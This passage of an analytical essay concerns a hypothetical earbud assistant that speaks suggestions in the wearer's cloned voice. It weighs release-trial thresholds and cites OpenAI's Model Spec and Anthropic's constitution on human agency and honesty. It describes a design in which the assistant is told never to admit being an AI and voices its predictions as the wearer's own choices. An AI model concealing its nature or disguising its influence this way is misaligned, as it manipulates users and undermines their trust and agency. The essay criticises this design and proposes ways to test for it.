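People who misattribute a sentence but make the same choices haven't been shown to suffer harm. If tests find only errors of attribution, a company should therefore keep the cloned voice out of unprompted advice about money, health and politics, but could still sell prompts about apples and soda. The 5-point limit is a judgement. In a product with two million users, a 5-point difference would mean 100,000 people choosing differently because of the disguise, which seems too many when the advice works against them. The researchers should repeat the tests after several months of ordinary use, since wearers may be much less alert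 by then.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Some of the rules set by the companies that supply the underlying models are relevant to this kind of product. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document now has five underlying values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

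Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a more specific passage, under which a model may raise things the user might care about on reflection, such as regret over an angry email, but shouldn't treat its own prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. Mirai comes close to doing this when it announces "No way. I'll stick with the apples" while the wearer is still reaching for the chocolate. Mirai's designers could reply that the wearer asked for such prompts, and the Spec lets users override many of its principles.

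Another part of the Spec could make influence harder to notice. By Mowshowitz's summary, it tells models to use what they know about a user silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but a wearer might not realise that advice to buy the cheaper plan is based on a remark they made six months ago about overspending.

Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for the character of its Claude models. The honesty section asks Claude to be non-manipulative, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, and says people must be able to trust what AIs say about themselves and the world. An instruction like Mirai's never to admit to being an AI assistant fits poorly with that. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic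 also warns that Claude may not always behave as intended.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but considers clear rules most useful when mistakes would be so severe that predictability and ease of evaluation become critical. That is a good argument for fixing the limits of a release trial in advance, because a company that has already built the product and announced a shipping date is in a poor position to judge whether a 6-point effect is acceptable.

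The company that builds the earbud chooses its voice and timing, so rules for the model can't solve the whole problem. The model may produce "I should take the cheaper one", which would mislead nobody in a chat window, without any information about who will hear it or in whose voice. Model suppliers could close this gap by making the tests a condition of using their models in such products.

Scoring only a model's replies can detect manipulative wording, but it can't measure source confusion, which happens in the listener. The 2026 experiments on covert persuasion and slanted autocomplete measured people's opinions but not whether they later mistook the AI's arguments for their own. Zindulka and colleagues measured that kind of mistake but not opinions. Developers who already run persuasion trials could measure both in the same people by contacting participants a week later, showing them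 the arguments again and asking who had thought of each one.
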